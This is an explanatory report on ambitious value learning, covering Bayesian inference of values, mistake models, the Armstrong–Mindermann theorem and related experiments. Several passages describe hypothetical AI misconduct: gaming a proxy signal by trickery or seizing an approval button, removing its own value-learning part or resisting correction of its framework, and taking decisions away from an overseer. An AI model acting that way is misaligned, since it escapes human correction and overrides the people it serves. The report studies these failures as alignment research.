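# Ambitious value learning and whether it can correct a wrong model of human values

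## What ambitious value learning proposes

Ambitious value learning is a proposal for setting the goal of a very capable artificial intelligence (AI). Its designers would build an AI that infers what people ultimately care about from their behaviour, instead of writing the goal down themselves. The AI would then act on its conclusions, ideally with better results than people could get for themselves. The proposal is part of AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Researchers developed the proposal's main ideas between 2011 and 2018.

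In this report, the learner is the AI that infers human values and acts on its estimate. The overseer is the person or group whose values the learner infers, and who can correct it or switch it off. A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, or to every whole history of events, with higher numbers for better ones. An agent with a utility function picks the action with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the utilities of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability.

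### The specification problem

The standard definition comes from *What is ambitious value learning?* by Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher (2018). Shah presents the idea as a possible answer to the specification problem, the problem of defining the behaviour that people would want from an AI system. A definition can count as an answer even if it requires infinite computing power or endless questions to a human, because getting a computer to produce the behaviour is a separate problem.

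Chess has a similar division. A program that searched the whole tree of possible games would play perfectly. No machine can build that tree, but the idea defines what practical shortcuts are meant to approximate. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) uses the example to argue for understanding a problem in theory before trusting a practical solution to it. Shah also borrows DeepMind's distinction between the ideal, design and revealed specifications, which Analytics India Magazine glosses as the wishes, the blueprint and the behaviour. Ambitious value learning aims for a design specification that exactly matches the ideal one.

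Shah assumes, without defending it, that the AI maximises the expected value of an explicit utility function. The usual defence is John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem that an agent whose preferences between gambles meet certain consistency conditions behaves as if it were maximising expected utility. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) objects to this starting point because rational choice theory covers how people should decide but not what they actually care about. Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, takes several impossibility theorems from ethics as a reason not to give a general AI a utility function.

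### Why not write the function by hand

If the assumption holds, someone could still try to write the utility function directly. The argument against doing so is that strongly optimising an incomplete goal can cause harm that the goal doesn't rule out. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, collected the main examples in *The Value Learning Problem* (2015). In one, a superintelligent system has the task of curing cancer without harming the patient. That goal doesn't rule out stealing resources, kidnapping test subjects or covering the biosphere with robotic laboratories. The system might understand what its makers meant and still have no reason to act on it, just as people know that natural selection shaped sex for reproduction but use contraception anyway.

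Another of Soares's examples is Bill Hibbard's 2001 proposal to train a simple program to recognise happy faces, voices and body language, and then build an AI that brings about as much recognised happiness as possible. A world full of tiny, cheap, smiling animatronic figures would score highest. Counting happy-looking things seems a fair measure in ordinary life, where nearly everything that looks happy in a human way is about two metres tall and matters morally. An optimiser would produce a very different world, because the count is highest when the figures are smallest. Hibbard later accepted the criticism. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has made the general point that if an objective depends on only some of the variables, the optimiser will often push the others to extreme values, and people may care about one of those.

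Patches do not help much, because the system is still maximising the same count. If the designers forbid animatronics, it may drug people, and if they forbid drugs, it may stimulate the brain's pleasure centres. Even weak searches find routes that nobody considered. Jon Bird and Paul Layzell reported in 2002 that an evolutionary algorithm used to develop an oscillating circuit had turned the tracks on its circuit board into a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby machines.

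*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that a complete utility function is impossible to specify, because no physical computer could map and evaluate every possibility. That argument doesn't establish impossibility by itself, since a short rule can score infinitely many cases without listing them, but nobody has such a rule for human values.

No programmer can write down a rule that picks out cats in a video, but a program can learn to find them from labelled examples. Perhaps an AI could learn human values in the same way, with the complexity coming from the data. A reader of Shah's post doubted that this avoids the problem of writing a utility function, and Shah largely agreed. The reader argued that someone still has to specify what counts as "the human" in the data, what to do when the human is inconsistent, and how to choose among the many goals that fit the same actions.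 A mistake in any of these choices can have the same result as a badly written utility function.

### The design in steps

The learner needs a set of candidate utility functions, which are its hypotheses about what the overseer values. It needs a prior, meaning a probability for each hypothesis before it sees any evidence. It needs an assumed link from values to behaviour, so that it can tell how likely each hypothesis makes a given act. Bayes' rule then turns the prior into a posterior, the probabilities after the evidence. If the overseer makes choice $c$, the posterior probability of a utility function $U$ is

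$$P(U \mid c) = \frac{P(c \mid U)\,P(U)}{\sum_{U'} P(c \mid U')\,P(U')}$$

Here $P(U)$ is the prior and $P(c \mid U)$ is the probability of the choice if $U$ is what the overseer values. The denominator adds up the same product over all hypotheses, so that the posterior probabilities sum to one.

The link $P(c \mid U)$ usually takes a form that researchers call noisily rational, or Boltzmann-rational. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, use it as a common language for many kinds of human feedback. In its simplest version, with $C$ as the set of options,

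$$P(c \mid U) = \frac{e^{\beta U(c)}}{\sum_{c' \in C} e^{\beta U(c')}}$$

The overseer chooses better options more often than worse ones, so she makes serious errors less often than minor ones. The number $\beta$ measures how rational she is. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) explains that she chooses at random when $\beta$ is zero. As $\beta$ grows without limit, her probability of picking the best option approaches one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) connects the formula with the psychologist Duncan Luce's work of 1959. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) applies it to people who are still finding out what they like, and also assumes that their own estimates approach the truth over time.

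A small example shows the parts at work. An overseer can get to the office by bus, which is quick, or on foot through a park. The learner considers two hypotheses. If she cares about time, the bus is worth 1 and the walk 0; if she cares about fresh air, the walk is worth 1 and the bus 0. The learner starts with a probability of 0.80 on time and 0.20 on air, and it sets $\beta$ to 1. One morning she walks. The formula gives that choice a probability of $e/(e+1)$, about 0.73, if she cares about air, and about 0.27 if she cares about time. The new probability that she cares about air is therefore

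$$\frac{0.73 \times 0.20}{0.73 \times 0.20 + 0.27 \times 0.80} \approx 0.40$$

A second walk raises it to 0.65 and a third to 0.83. If $\beta$ were 3, a single walk would have raised it to 0.83, and if $\beta$ were zero, no number of walks would have changed it. How much the learner infers from an act therefore depends on what it assumes about her errors. The hardest part of the proposal is telling values from mistakes. If she walked only because she had misread the timetable, the learner has drawn the wrong conclusion about her values.

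In the last step, the learner acts on what it has learned. Suppose it plans the overseer's journey and knows of a cycle path that she has never heard of, which both hypotheses rate at 0.7. Before any evidence, the bus is the best choice, with an expected utility of 0.80. After one walk, the cycle path is best at 0.70, against 0.60 for the bus and 0.40 for the walk. After three walks, the walk through the park is best. The cycle path is a modest example of what makes the proposal ambitious. Because the learner estimates what the overseer's choices were meant to achieve, it can recommend something she has never done.

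When the evidence consists of behaviour like this, the method is a form of inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program gets a reward function, which scores what happens as it acts, and searches for behaviour that earns a high total. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function from behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem for optimal behaviour in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), and later versions allow for noise. Jeon and colleagues extend the update to comparisons between two options, instructions in words, a push on a robot's arm, and use of the off switch. A person who switches a robot off could have left it running, so the robot can infer that she would rather it stop than do whatever it was about to do.

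This evidence covers only a small part of what people care about. A person's route to work, for example, reveals little about what they want for their great-grandchildren. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) calls this the value generalization problem, and argues that it has a solution because human values have a rational structure in which some values generate others. A learner could then use the values it has already inferred to infer others that it has never seen in action. That would help only if the learner's assumptions about the structure were right, so the approach relies more on the prior and less on the data.

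### From Dewey to Shah

The idea of aiming an AI at something deeper than people's present instructions is older than the formal design. In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition, in which a superintelligence would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought more clearly and had longer to deliberate. *Positive Alignment* (2026) discusses this proposal under the heading of ambitious value learning, but does not assume that human flourishing leads to one coherent endpoint.

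Daniel Dewey supplied a decision rule. A reinforcement learning agent maximises a sum of rewards; Dewey (2011), in *Learning what to value*, put in its place an expected utility over a pool of possible utility functions. The blog post *Value learners & wireheading* restates the rule in plain words. The agent looks through every possible future course of its actions and observations. It values each one by the probabilities that the utility functions would have if that future came about, and it also weights each future by how likely its action makes it. Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, writes the value of a possible world $w$, in the version that the philosopher Nick Bostrom adapted from Dewey, in this way (with the notation slightly simplified):

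$$\hat{U}(w) = \sum_i U_i(w)\,P(U_i \text{ is correct} \mid w)$$

Correcting a model of human values requires a standard to correct it against, and Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) discusses what that standard could be. Bostrom calls the task of getting an AI to pursue one's goals the value-loading problem. *Superintelligence 20*, part of a reading group's notes on the book, lists alternatives to value learning, including hand-coding, artificial evolution and reinforcement learning. For value learning, the designers must at least point to a criterion. One option in the book, which *Superintelligence 21* credits to the researcher Paul Christiano, is whatever a precisely specified virtual human would report as his values after a great deal of computing time. In Bostrom's own, simpler illustration, an AI has the goal of realising the values that someone has described in a sealed envelope.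 As the AI learns about the writer, its guesses about those values improve. This learning, in the words that Petersen quotes from Bostrom, "changes only the AI's beliefs about the goal".

The reading group's notes use an example to distinguish value learning from reinforcement learning. An owner keeps calling certain actions "friendly". A reinforcement learner might come to maximise how often it hears the word, by trickery if that works. A value learner would treat the word as evidence of something hidden, and evidence obtained by trickery would be worthless to it. One participant objected that, however people label the data, the machine cannot tell the label from the truth it stands for, and that stealing the button that records approval fits the training examples as well as earning the approval does. Others replied that a learner with the right model of where the words come from would not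 make that mistake. These points can both be true, because the value learner's advantage depends on that model, which somebody has to put into the machine.

Soares's paper, which MIRI released in January 2015 (MIRI, *New report*, 2015), mostly lists unsolved problems. In one, an AI learns to make diamond from examples described in terms of carbon atoms. If it later adopts a physics of protons, neutrons and electrons, it may find no "carbon atoms" in its new picture of the world and become indifferent between nearly all outcomes. Soares also found the existing versions of inverse reinforcement learning too narrow, because they describe preferences in terms of what a person observes. For example, someone whose friend is in danger may be content with a false report that the friend is safe, though most people would not want that outcome if they knew the facts.

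Three years later, Shah defined ambitious value learning at the start of *Value Learning*, a sequence by several writers. The goal is to find a utility function that captures what humans care about. An AI that is better than humans at optimising this function could then improve the world for them more than they could themselves. Much other work on inverse reinforcement learning aims to imitate people, so it can at best match them. Shah told readers that the sequence would argue that ambitious value learning is difficult and probably the wrong aim.

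### What the idealisation leaves out

Shah tests the idea in its most favourable setting by assuming the learner has as much computing power and data as it could use. Besides records of what people have done, the learner can put a person into any simulated environment, however complicated, with false memories of the life that led there, and observe what the person does.

This lets Shah set aside three practical problems. A real learner may have to act on its estimate of the utility function before that estimate has settled. Circumstances may change so much that a utility function learned earlier no longer holds, which machine learning researchers call distributional shift. The search for a good utility function, or for good actions under it, may also stop at a local minimum, a solution that no small change improves even though much better ones exist.

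One reader of the post objected that unlimited simulation does not give a consistent target. The reader argued that a person with different memories is a different person with different values, so the answers from the simulated lives may conflict. Shah suggested starting from the person as she is now, with her real memories. Shah also conceded that if each new set of experiences makes a new person with new values, any plan to have an AI optimise a human utility function is doomed, however the AI learns that function.

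A related dispute was whether people have a "true" utility function at all, given how often they contradict themselves. Shah answered that one could in principle rank all possible sequences of actions, take the best, and find a utility function for which it is optimal. Another reader replied that "best" brings the difficulty back, because whoever does the ranking will face hard judgement calls and worry about getting them wrong by a standard nobody can state. Shah agreed that "best" was a normative term. Shah's argument establishes that there is a utility function to learn only if one already accepts that such a ranking exists, and it doesn't help the learner find that function.

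### Ambitious and narrow value learning

Christiano's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning* describes the two approaches as ends of a spectrum. At the ambitious end, the AI learns a person's preferences over very long-term outcomes well enough to keep pursuing them if she died tomorrow. Its subgoals over months and years may be quite different from hers if it calculates that they serve her better. At the narrow end, it learns the subgoals she is pursuing now, such as getting an appointment on Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, or fixing one bug without introducing others.

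Christiano thinks the ambitious end of value learning is very hard. It needs answers to questions on which people are unsure and contradict themselves, such as how to weigh their own welfare against other people's. Those answers must also extend to population ethics (how to value lives that may or may not come to exist) and to technologies nobody has foreseen. Christiano suspects that in many of these cases there is no single thing a person wants.

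Narrow value learning has a weakness, because people will eventually want machines to make far better plans than they can. Christiano argues that it can do more than it seems to. People have clear intermediate goals, such as staying in effective control of their AI systems or better understanding what they want, and a narrow learner could pursue these goals inventively while continuing to ask questions. It could also help remove errors from a person's deliberation, and the outcome of that deliberation could then define her values. The goal of staying in control is the most directly relevant to correction. A learner that has picked up this goal from its overseer has a learned reason to let her correct it, provided it has learned what she means by "control".

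Shah's *What is narrow value learning?*, from January 2019, defines narrow value learning differently, as producing the behaviour people want in some limited domain, with no expectation that it will carry over to novel circumstances. Imitation counts under this definition, even if the system represents no values. A reader pointed out that imitation would fall outside Christiano's definition, which requires the AI to learn goals, and Shah answered that the two definitions described the same thing in different ways. The domain can widen gradually, from a person's taste in food to her life goals. A system that behaved well on every possible input would amount to ambitious value learning plus a method of carrying it out.

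Shah considers nearly all research on preference learning, including inverse reinforcement learning, to be narrow. Most experiments on learned rewards therefore involve small domains, and applying their results to ambitious value learning requires a further argument.

### The question of stability

No learner will begin with a perfect prior, a complete set of hypotheses and a true account of how people err, so what matters is whether it can correct these flaws as it learns. Bostrom's envelope gives some reason for optimism. If the goal is fixed and only the learner's beliefs about it change, more evidence should make those beliefs more accurate. But the learner uses its own assumptions to interpret the evidence, and it can correct a mistaken belief about the goal far more easily than a mistake in those assumptions.

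The learner may also have reasons to keep its mistakes. Soares describes a system that rates a world of smiling animatronics highly and predicts that further training would lower the rating. Judged by its current ratings, the system would do better to remove the part of itself that learns values, if it can. Soares and Fallenstein point out that uncertainty about values does not remove the danger, because an agent that learns its values by observation still has an incentive to resist changes to its learning framework, even if that framework is flawed. However, research on assistance games, in which a human and an AI share a reward that only the human knows, has identified conditions under which an uncertain learner does better by accepting correction.

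One question is whether a learner that starts with a partly wrong model of human values will move towards the right one, stay where it is or drift away. Another is whether the learner will let the overseer fix the error if she notices it first.

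## Separating what people value from the mistakes they make

The learner has reason to recommend the cycle path only if it assumes that the overseer doesn't use it because she doesn't know about it. If it assumed that she knew every route and always took the best one, the fact that she never cycles would be evidence that she dislikes cycling.

A learner that treats all of an overseer's behaviour as optimal can do no better than copy her wherever it can predict what she would do. To outperform her, it needs a mistake model, which is a set of assumptions about how her behaviour departs from what would best serve her values.

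The noisily rational formula is a mistake model that allows only for random slips, but people also err repeatedly in the same direction. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. Psychologists call this the planning fallacy. A learner that knows only about random slips can't tell whether the student underestimated the work and wanted to finish sooner, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. If the learner blames the wrong bias, such as a craving for immediate pleasure, it may conclude that the student enjoys long nights of writing and delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

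### The easy goal inference problem

Paul Christiano isolated this difficulty by removing all the practical ones. In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, an essay on the website Arbital, he assumes the AI has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The AI has to find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano called this problem "easy" because a real learner would have much less data and computing power, but he still considered it wide open.

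Making models more accurate, the usual way machine learning progresses, can't help here because the table already predicts the person perfectly. An AI that acted on the table would do exactly what she would do, including her mistakes. To do better, it has to know which parts of her behaviour are mistakes, and the table doesn't mark them. Two models can predict her equally well and disagree completely about when she went wrong. For this reason, Christiano calls the error model "the main affair". Christiano expected ordinary progress in AI to produce good predictions of human behaviour anyway, and so wanted researchers to work on what that progress would leave unsolved.

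Separating values from mistakes is manageable in narrow domains. People drive from one place to another more or less rationally, and a simple model of their errors is about right. Designing a city or running a company is harder to model because the consequences spread far beyond any simple domain. Christiano doubts that describing how people depart from the rational pursuit of fixed goals is any easier than describing human behaviour as a whole. Evolution built the brain out of many interacting processes. The most principled answer to what the brain optimises is probably reproductive success, which is not what anyone wants the learner to find.

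Cognitive science might solve the problem, but Christiano thinks it is more likely to show that the question was badly defined. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) supports that possibility by noting that some human values may be incommensurable, meaning that no common scale measures them. A utility function would then leave something out, and it would be unclear what a "mistake" departs from. One reader of Christiano's essay replied that the learner may need to understand only the few human limitations that matter for catastrophic actions, rather than all human error. That would make the task smaller, but the learner would still need to know which limitations those are.

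### Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turned the difficulty into a theorem. They describe a person by two hidden parts. A reward function $R$ gives a number between −1 and 1 to every action in every state. A planner $p$ takes the reward function and produces a policy $\pi$, a rule for what the person does in each state. The planner contains all her rationality, biases and ignorance. The learner knows the policy perfectly and looks for a pair that would produce it:

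$$p(R) = \pi$$

Any pair that satisfies this equation is compatible with her behaviour. The first result is that behaviour alone doesn't rule out any reward function, because every reward function forms a compatible pair with the planner that ignores it and always outputs $\pi$.

Researchers already knew that many reward functions can explain the same optimal behaviour. Watching an optimal agent in enough different environments removes the harmful part of that ambiguity. This doesn't help when the agent's rationality is also unknown, because the learner can always adjust the planner to fit the observed behaviour. Using an earlier theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann show that for any policy the learner follows, there is a reward function on which its shortfall is at least half the maximum possible.

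Three compatible pairs are especially simple, and the authors call them degenerate:

- In the perfectly rational pair, the person always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever she actually does and 0 for everything else.
- In the perfectly anti-rational pair, she always takes the action with the lowest reward, and the reward is −1 for whatever she does and 0 for everything else.
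- In the indifferent pair, the reward is 0 everywhere and her planner produces the same behaviour whatever the reward.

Suppose the overseer wants to get to work early, and the bus would get her there sooner than walking. One morning she misreads the timetable, thinks she has missed the bus, and walks. The table compares the true explanation of this choice with the degenerate ones and with a version of the true explanation in which every sign is reversed.

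| Explanation | How she chooses | Reward for walking | Reward for the bus | What a learner would do for her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | Picks what she believes is best, having misread the timetable | 0 | 1 | Get her onto the bus |
| Perfectly rational | Picks the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Have her walk |
| Perfectly anti-rational | Picks the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Get her onto the bus |
| Indifferent | Walks whatever the reward | 0 | 0 | Anything at all |
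| Mirror image of the true one | Picks what she believes is worst, having misread the timetable | 0 | −1 | Have her walk |

All five explanations predict that she walks. A system using the perfectly rational pair would imitate her, because that pair implies that every act is the best one available. A system using the anti-rational pair would recommend the bus, which is also what the true pair supports, but only because it would recommend the opposite of everything she does. On a morning when she reads the timetable correctly and catches the bus, it would recommend walking.

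### Why simplicity does not help

When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object.

Their argument starts from the fact that every compatible pair already contains the policy, since running the planner on the reward function produces it. No compatible pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy. But a programmer who has the policy can build any of the degenerate pairs from it with a few more lines of code, such as "give 1 if the action matches the policy, and 0 otherwise". If $K$ is complexity and $c$ is the length of those extra lines, then for each degenerate pair $(p_d, R_d)$ and every compatible pair $(p, R)$,

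$$K(p_d, R_d) \le K(p, R) + c$$

The degenerate pairs are thus always among the simplest. The mirror image of the true pair adds only two minus signs, so it is about as simple. Selecting for simple explanations therefore doesn't favour what the overseer wants over the exact opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann also believe that the true pair is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones, so Occam's razor would count against it. They argue for this but call it a conjecture. A reasonable account of a person must say how strong each of her biases is. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements of what counts as rational also differ between cultures and individuals, and one person's judgement can change after she hears an argument. An account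 that settles all these questions contains information that the policy doesn't.

Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't single out the true pair. Counting running time as well as program length still leaves the indifferent pair among the simplest. A preference for simple rewards favours the indifferent pair, whose reward is zero everywhere, and a preference for simple planners favours the perfectly rational one. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex excludes all three bad pairs, but the authors expect others to pass that test. The argument does depend on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the true pair has the shortest code, but they would need to know the true pair first.

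The theorem shows why a learner may be unable to correct a wrong model of human values. Every compatible pair predicts the overseer's policy with certainty, so updating by Bayes' rule doesn't change their relative odds. If the prior makes the perfectly rational pair fifty times as probable as the true one, it will still be fifty times as probable after any amount of observation. The overseer can't fix this by objecting, because her policy includes everything she would say and every compatible pair already predicts it. Under the perfectly rational pair, she objects because she finds objecting rewarding. If the learner's model of her mistakes excludes the truth altogether, more evidence can even make the learner more confident in a wrong answer.

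However, the theorem applies to a learner that knows nothing about how rational people are, and it doesn't establish how much the learner would need to know. People infer each other's wishes every day, so they must share some assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and compare their result to David Hume's claim that no one can derive what ought to be from what is. In *Future directions for ambitious value learning* (2018), Rohin Shah wonders whether people are born with such assumptions. A reader suggested that people use their own brains to simulate others with similar brains, which would explain why they find it harder to read people whose minds work unusually. If so, workable assumptions exist, but people may not be able to write them down.

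A good mistake model also creates a danger. If the overseer is not fully rational, the learner can score higher on her own reward function by taking decisions away from her. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that their formalism cannot represent self-determination, so taking away her decisions counts as helping her under it.

### Building in known biases

The most direct way to supply the missing assumptions is to describe particular biases by hand. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) does this for false beliefs and temptation. It gives the example of a person who smokes every day but wishes to quit. A model that explains her smoking as a taste for cigarettes plus random noise may predict her behavior well, but it misses what she values.

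Hyperbolic discounting can model temptation. It values a reward at a delay of $d$ days at $1/(1+kd)$ of its full value. If $k$ is 1, \$100 now is worth 100 to a person and \$110 tomorrow is worth 55, so she takes the money now. Thirty days earlier, the same two sums are worth about 3.2 and 3.4 to her, so she prefers to wait for the larger one. A naive planner doesn't foresee this change of mind, while a sophisticated planner does and arranges to avoid the temptation.

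One program considers many possible people, who differ in tastes, beliefs, discounting, foresight and noise, and uses Bayes' rule to infer all of these together. In one test, a person chooses a doughnut shop twice and a vegetarian café once, taking a longer route to the café that avoids a doughnut shop. The program gives a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the café. A version that doesn't model temptation infers that she prefers doughnuts and treats the café visit as noise. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54% (plus or minus seven points) thought she preferred the café.

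People were therefore almost evenly split, so their agreement with the program is weak evidence that it was right. Evans and colleagues say that finding better standards than human judgement is a priority for later work. Their method relies on the list of biases being complete enough and on each bias having roughly the right mathematical form. It also makes a normative assumption by treating the plan the person makes in advance as her real preference and eating the doughnut as a lapse. The same trips would fit a person who really values doughnuts and makes overly strict plans.

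*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) later extended the list of mistakes to include confusing a goal with a similar one, planning only a few steps ahead, and slipping when carrying out a plan. In one of its puzzles, an agent heading for a red gem uses its only key on the wrong door and locks itself out. Human observers still recognise the red gem as the goal, but the noisily rational model shifts probability towards a yellow gem because the agent can still reach that one. Across 16 such scenes, the richer model's inferences had a correlation of 0.87 with those of human observers, higher than any simpler model's. It did slightly worse than the noisily rational model when the only mistakes were slips of action. The experimenters also gave it a short list of possible goals, which no one has for human values as a whole.

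A known bias can even help the learner. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a person choosing between two rewards on either side of a hole. A rational person keeps away from the hole whatever the rewards are worth, so the learner can't tell from her behaviour which one she prefers. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so the learner can infer her preference, but only if it knows she is an optimist.

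### Learning the biases from data

Nobody has a complete list of human biases, so researchers have also tried to learn the planner from behaviour. The theorem rules this out without extra assumptions, and Shah and colleagues tried to find how few would be enough. They assume that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. They also assume either that the learner knows what the person wanted in some of the tasks, or that the person is close to optimal. Without one of these, a learner that watched an optimal person could conclude that she was trying to minimise her reward.

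The experiment used simulated demonstrators on randomly generated 14-by-14 grids, with rewards or penalties on seven squares. There were six types of demonstrator: an optimal one, a naive and a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, a myopic one that saw only nearby rewards, and two that were overconfident or underconfident about where their moves would take them. Each type also had a noisy version, making twelve demonstrators in total. A neural network designed for planning served as the planner, and training adjusted it to match 8,000 demonstrations.

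When the learner was given the rewards for 7,000 of these demonstrations, it trained the planner on them and then inferred the rewards behind the other 1,000. When it was given no rewards, it first trained the planner to imitate a simulated optimal agent, then adjusted both the planner and the rewards to fit the real demonstrations. The score was the reward an optimal agent would earn by pursuing the inferred goals, as a share of the maximum possible.

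Learning the demonstrators' biases worked better than assuming the wrong ones. Averaged over all twelve demonstrators, the learner scored 89.5% when given some of the rewards and about 86% under the assumption that demonstrators were near-optimal. The same type of network scored 79.7% when it modeled every demonstrator as noisily rational and 67.0% when it modeled them all as optimal.

However, the neural network only approximated a planner, and the approximation made the results much worse. The table shows the results for the optimal demonstrator and how often each method predicted the demonstrator's actions after the grid's walls had moved.

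| Method | Reward earned | Actions predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Planner learned from tasks with known rewards | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Planner and rewards learned together, starting near optimal | 88.5% | 63.6% |
| Planner and rewards learned together, without that start | 2.6% | 72.4% |
| Exact planner, assumed in advance | 98.1% | 25.7% |

Shah and colleagues conclude that the loss from approximate planning outweighs the gain from learning biases. This holds for demonstrators that make no random errors. The exact planner scored at least 87% on all of them, even though it wrongly treated the biased ones as optimal. It failed on some of the demonstrators that do make random errors, scoring about 9% on two of them, and it averaged only 71.9% across all twelve demonstrators.

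The two right-hand columns support Christiano's argument. The method that predicted actions best recovered almost none of the reward, and the method that recovered the most reward predicted actions worst. (Several moves are often equally good on a grid, so even knowing the goals perfectly wouldn't give perfect predictions.) Success depended on assuming that the demonstrator was nearly optimal, which was safe for most of these simulated agents. It is much less safe for people making decisions about climate policy or their own distant future, where their values matter most. As the authors acknowledge, people's biases may also differ between kinds of task.

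### Armstrong's explicit assumptions

In later work, Stuart Armstrong looks for evidence beyond behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who holds a very strong hand and calls a bet from Bob. She may want to win money, and believe from the cards that she will. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and believe from his confident manner that his hand is even better. The two reward functions are opposites in this situation, but both explain the call. Someone who could observe Alice's reasoning would see whether she was relying on the cards or on Bob's behaviour, and whether she called because she expected to win or to lose.

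Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) introduces the research agenda that followed. The AI does most of the inference, but people have to build in the right assumptions, definitions and method for combining preferences. Armstrong's central assumption is that the comparisons a person makes in her own mental model of the world count as her preferences. For example, she might imagine herself rich instead of poor with everything else unchanged. Armstrong acknowledges that this assumption is a choice and that no fact about the world requires it.

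The AI would discover these comparisons by asking short hypothetical questions, chosen to avoid pushing her into an unusual state of mind. It would weight the comparisons by strength and add them up. Her metapreferences, which are preferences about her own values, would then raise or lower some of the weights. Suppose she wants to date someone because she thinks it would make her happy and respected. The AI would record happiness and respect as what she wants, and if she was wrong that dating this person would bring them, it would steer her away.

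This avoids the theorem, which concerns only behaviour, but the learner now has to know which patterns in a brain stand for "rich" or "respected". It must also extend her comparisons to situations she has never imagined. One reader of the agenda values positive conscious experience but couldn't say which physical systems have it, and doubted that standard machine learning could identify them. Armstrong agreed that it couldn't yet. AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022) covers his later work on this problem, which asks how an AI should extend a concept like "hot dog" to a sausage-and-bread combination it has never seen. Another reader concluded that once people have fixed the procedure, the AI has no separate set of "actual preferences" to check its answer against. People therefore have to notice any error in the procedure themselves.

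Shah's survey mentions lighter assumptions, for example that what people say about their values should mostly agree with what they do. Another proposal is to ask people how they want to live while they work out their values, and to learn the rest from the lives they choose. Shah notes that schemes like this usually contain a hidden mistake model, which here is the assumption that people aren't mistaken when they say how they want to live. Giving the learner a range of possible utility functions doesn't remove the need for such assumptions, because once it has taken in all the evidence, it maximises their average, which is itself a utility function.

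### Confusing means with ends

A learner can also go wrong when the overseer has made no mistake. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) begins with a woman who chooses vegetables over ice cream. A learner can't tell from this choice alone whether she enjoys vegetables or dislikes them and eats them for her health. A good assistant would cook more vegetables in the first case and look for a healthier ice cream in the second.

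People choose means based on beliefs that can be false. In *Expectation Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) imagine a supervisor who wants a robot to reach a safe state by pressing one of two switches, but has mixed up the switches. They argue that no reward function would both satisfy her and bring the robot to safety. Rewarding the robot for reaching the safe state, rather than for pressing a particular switch, would seem to do both. But if she has rewarded pressing a switch, the robot needs to work out what she expected that to achieve, which their method tries to infer.

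Marklund and colleagues ask how much harm results when a learned reward function gives some credit to means. They distinguish the reward of a state, $r$, from its value, $V_*$, which also counts the reward that a person can expect to follow from it. A learned reward function $\hat{r}$ conflates the two if, apart from changes of scale and the addition of a constant,

$$\hat{r} = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta V_*$$

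where $\beta$, the degree of conflation, is above zero and at most one.

The example has three states: a waiting state with reward 0, a stepping stone with reward −1, and a goal with a large reward $M$. Each attempt to reach the stepping stone from the waiting state succeeds with a small probability $\epsilon$. The agent can stay at the stepping stone or move on to the goal, and from the goal it returns to the waiting state.

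Suppose $M$ is 100 and $\epsilon$ is 0.01. A full circuit takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step, the best possible result. Now suppose the learned reward function wrongly gives the stepping stone 5 instead of −1. Under the learned reward, a circuit earns about 1.03 per step, while staying on the stepping stone earns 5 per step. The agent therefore stays there forever, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible result. With these numbers, a degree of conflation just over 2% is enough to cause this, because the value of the stepping stone is nearly as high as that of the goal.

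The main theorem generalises the example. For any fixed degree of conflation, however small, the agent ends up with the worst possible result if $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ small enough. This happens because, in this environment, the agent can't visit the rewarding state often and can visit a valuable but unrewarding state as often as it likes.

A further theorem connects this to AI systems that learn from human preferences. In a common method, introduced by Christiano and colleagues in 2017, people compare two short pieces of behaviour, and the program assumes that they prefer the one with more reward. But people also consider what each piece leads to. If they compare single steps from the same starting point, and judge them by the reward so far plus the value of the state reached, the reward so far cancels out. With unlimited data, the program learns the value function and treats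 it as the reward. In the three-state example, this produces the worst result for almost any $M$ above 1 when $\epsilon$ is small.

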